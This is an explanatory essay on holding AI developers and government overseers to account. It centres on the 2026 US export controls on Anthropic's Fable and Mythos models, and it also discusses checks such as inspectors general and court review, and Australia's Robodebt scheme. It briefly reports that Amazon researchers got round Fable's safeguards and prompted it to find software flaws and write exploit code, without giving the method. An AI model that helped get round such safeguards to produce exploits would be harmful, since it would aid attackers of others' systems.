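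5. **Consequences for both the developer and the auditor.** The regulator should be able to order a correction or stop a dangerous model. A negligent auditor should risk its licence and, within limits, a lawsuit.

None of the American texts in the table clearly provides all five. With so few developers, the simplest way to get most of the five would be for a government agency to run the inspections and hire private specialists for the parts its staff cannot do. The specialists would work for the agency, so a developer could not replace them for writing a harsh report. They could still face political pressure, but a law could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to publish a summary of every inspection by a fixed date. Private auditors would become more useful if the number of frontier developers grew from five to fifty, because the agency could then spend its time checking the auditors.

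## Who holds the government overseers to account?

Courts, legislatures and internal watchdogs can hold government overseers to account, but usually only after the overseers have acted. In June 2026 the US government, without publishing its reasons, made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. It reversed the decision 18 days later after private talks. Critics of oversight fear that a government that can stop a dangerous model could use the same power to punish a company for its politics. Governments also buy AI from the companies they oversee, which gives them another reason to favour some companies over others.

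Mehta lists several ways a government could abuse a body that collects safety reports from developers. The government could use the reports to spy on what developers can do, force developers to help intelligence services, demand backdoors (hidden ways into a system), or retaliate against companies that have lost political favour. Even if reporting starts out voluntary, a later government could make it compulsory and use the reports for something else.

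### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have found a way around Fable's safeguards |
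| 12 June, 5.21pm | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that requires a licence before any foreigner may use either model |
| 12 June, by 10pm | Anthropic takes both models offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |

The letter restricted only foreigners, but under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and some of its staff were foreign, so it had to shut out everyone.

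Accounts of the hours before the letter differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico's reporting, says that Bessent, Lutnick and others spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a source close to Anthropic says that the company had no earlier warning that the government saw Fable as a security threat, and that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes to respond.

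#### What evidence did the government have?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

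Officials saw the evidence differently. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official recalls that officials showed Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". They may also have had another reason to act. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that an organisation linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this with it. The difference between the two reasons matters because a better filter could fix the problem Amazon found but would not stop a customer from passing the model's abilities to China.

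It is also unclear what standard the government applied. Suppose Fable can find 100 serious flaws in a bank's software, and models already on sale can find 95 of them. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways to decide whether to restrict Fable. Officials could consider how much danger the extra five flaws add, as Anthropic in effect argued they should, or they could restrict Fable because it can find serious flaws at all. The second, stricter test makes sense if nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and it is easier to apply, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The government had published no rule that linked test results to restrictions.

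#### What part did the testers play?

Transformer reports that CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic withdrew it, but to have had little influence on the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

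Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's experts thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as a threat to national security. Both judgements could be right, since a strong system can still have one serious hole. But the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

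#### How did the government reverse the decision?

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Lutnick then lifted the controls, but TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* reports that he reserved the right to restore them if Anthropic broke its commitments.

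Trump promised in his order of 2 June that the testing scheme would not create a compulsory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one under a different law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration. A developer is not really free to refuse such a request if it expects export controls in response.

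#### Was it a punishment?

There are grounds for suspicion. David Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of using fear to win regulation that suited it, and the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. But the warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13bn in Anthropic and so had little reason to invent a problem. The government also restrained OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, and it lifted the controls within three weeks.

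This evidence fits a real security scare, a grudge, or possibly both. A published explanation would have helped outsiders tell which, especially if it had included the testers' findings.

The case supports the fear that officials will use their powers abruptly and in secret. But they did not need a new AI law to do this, so refusing to pass one would not have protected Anthropic. A law could offer more protection if it specified when the government may stop a model and barred officials from using vaguer powers for the same purpose. Without that bar, the law would only add to the powers officials can choose from.

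### When the regulator is also a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. Press accounts agree that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, according to Wingrove and Metz in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin*. This barred defence contractors from using its models for Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan write that the government had never applied this label to an American business before, and that the administration also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

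Any customer can refuse a contract, but most cannot also stop other companies from using the supplier's product on their projects. Anthropic sued, and by late June it had won at least one early ruling, according to *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026).

Within a few months, one department had penalised Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use, and another had stopped the company's models because their safeguards seemed too weak. A government can hold both positions if it wants few limits on itself and strict ones on everyone else. But a safety rule that annoys an important customer is harder for developers to defend if that customer also regulates them.

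A government can also be too lenient with an AI company whose products it buys. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* links to a report that the California governor's office has promoted a 50% discount for state agencies on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. California also enforces SB 53, which applies to Anthropic. If state agencies come to rely on Claude, a penalty that disrupted the service would hurt the state as well. It helps that Californians elect their attorney general separately, so the official who brings SB 53 cases does not work for the governor. Other governments could similarly separate the officials who buy AI from those who decide whether to penalise its makers.

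### Should the testers report to the White House?

Critics of CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House worry that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, according to an Associated Press article that ABC News published. Others expect the arrangement to bring the centre more influence and money.

The Fable case partly supports both views. CAISI tested the model but was far removed from the people who made the decision, so direct access to the president's advisers might have helped. Britain's experience also suggests that closeness to political leaders need not ruin a testing body. Jade Leung of UK AISI is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute still publishes research that embarrasses developers.

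But CAISSI could have access to the president's advisers without letting them control its findings. A law could require it to brief the White House while leaving its scientists to decide what their reports conclude. The new arrangement has no such protection, and the White House had already stopped the centre from publishing. More influence would do little good if officials passed on only the findings they liked, so the critics have the stronger case for now.

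Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. The Department of Energy has experience with national security and large computers. The Department of War would be a worse choice, because it buys AI for the armed forces and has already had a dispute with one supplier over limits on how the AI can be used.

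### Which checks could restrain an overseer?

#### Independence in law

A law can give an agency its own duties and budget, set a fixed term for its director, and forbid ministers from changing its findings. This makes interference harder and more visible. Such a law cannot stop a legislature from cutting the agency's budget, and in the United States the Constitution limits how far Congress can protect officials from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had tried to prevent this.

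An agency that no politician can control may be slow, careless or hostile to the industry, and voters have no easy way to correct it. It is therefore safer to protect the testers' findings from politicians than to protect every decision to stop a model, because those decisions involve political judgements about how much risk to accept.

#### A duty to publish

If a law had required CAISI to publish a summary of each test within, say, 30 days, the public could have learned whether Fable gave attackers anything they did not already have. Officials could still have restricted the model against the testers' advice, but they would have had to defend that decision.

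Some findings should stay secret because they would help attackers, at least until the developer fixes the fault. But a summary can leave out the method and still report which ability worried the testers, how the model compared with others, and what they recommended. Officials may also classify findings that are merely embarrassing.

A closed review could guard against this. A few judges or legislators with security clearance would read the complete evidence, hear from the company, and publish whether the evidence supported the decision. They would need their own technical adviser so they didn't have to rely on the agency to explain its own tests. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has faced a similar problem since 1978, because it usually hears only the government's side. In 2015 Congress told it to appoint outside experts to argue in some important cases.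 A closed review of an AI model would be easier to make fair, since the developer already knows the model and could take part.

#### Reasons that a court can review

A court can order the government to explain a decision and can cancel one that goes beyond the law. The government's legal position on Fable looked weak. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal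 ground".

Even so, courts are a limited check. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions under it from the usual form of judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with staff in Canada, sued on the ground that the government had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead. A company that is losing sales every day and will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason to settle even if it expects to win. And if the government lifts a restriction within weeks, a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on.

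A better law would require written reasons when the order takes effect and a hearing within days. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

#### Hearings and subpoenas

The House committee's July hearing established that the letter to Anthropic had not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as an export licence application normally would. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler explained that this kind of letter does not need their agreement. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before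 giving it more money for enforcement.

From January, Democratic chairs will be able to demand the internal record. WilmerHale expects them to ask about CAISSI's independence and about how the Pentagon's relations with developers have affected what it buys. But a subpoena is weaker against an official than against a company. The president can claim that his advisers' discussions are confidential, and the Justice Department, which answers to him, decides whether to prosecute an official who refuses to testify. Congress's control of budgets may be more effective. Kessler's bureau was asking for a 147% increase in enforcement funding, to $301m, so it had a reason to keep the committee satisfied.

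#### Inspectors general

Most large American agencies have an inspector general, an internal investigator who has access to the agency's records and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Transportation Department's inspector general helped establish what the FAA had missed about the Boeing 737 MAX. The Commerce Department's inspector general could compare CAISI's test results with the reasons officials gave for restricting Fable, without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

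Inspectors general cannot reverse a decision, and their investigations often take a year or more. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

#### Purpose limits and expiry dates

Mehta would forbid officials to use safety reports for anything except safety and would penalize those who did. Developers would also leave model weights, users' data and most trade secrets out of the reports. Leaving this information out is more reliable than restricting its use, because officials cannot misuse information they never receive, while a restriction works only if someone can discover violations and enforce it.

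Mehta also wants the whole system to expire unless the legislature renews it. This would give a new Congress a chance to end a system that a president had abused. But a legislature can miss a deadline by accident. A US law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time. Short expiry dates suit individual orders better than whole agencies. If Lutnick's letter had been set to expire after 14 days unless he published his reasons, he would have had to publish them by 26 June to keep it in force.

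#### Other jurisdictions

California and the European Union can make up for a lenient federal government, but they cannot cancel an order from Washington to shut down a model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials were frustrated to depend on decisions in Washington when the controls cut off their access.

Foreign testers can still supply independent evidence. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, so it could have told the public whether the American government's concern was reasonable. Doing so would have risked offending an ally, and the institute could not have restored anyone's access.

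### Robodebt

Governments also need oversight when they use automated systems themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, tried to identify people who had been overpaid welfare. It often averaged a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost the job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no income and correctly claimed benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove the calculation wrong. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76bn from roughly 433,000 people. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that reviewing a system's individual decisions comes too late if the fault lies in its design. Robodebt is a good example because the averaging method itself was unlawful. Government lawyers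 had warned of this in 2014. A tribunal ruled against the method in 2017, but its decisions were not public, and the government neither appealed nor stopped. It abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, did not report until July 2023, when it called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".
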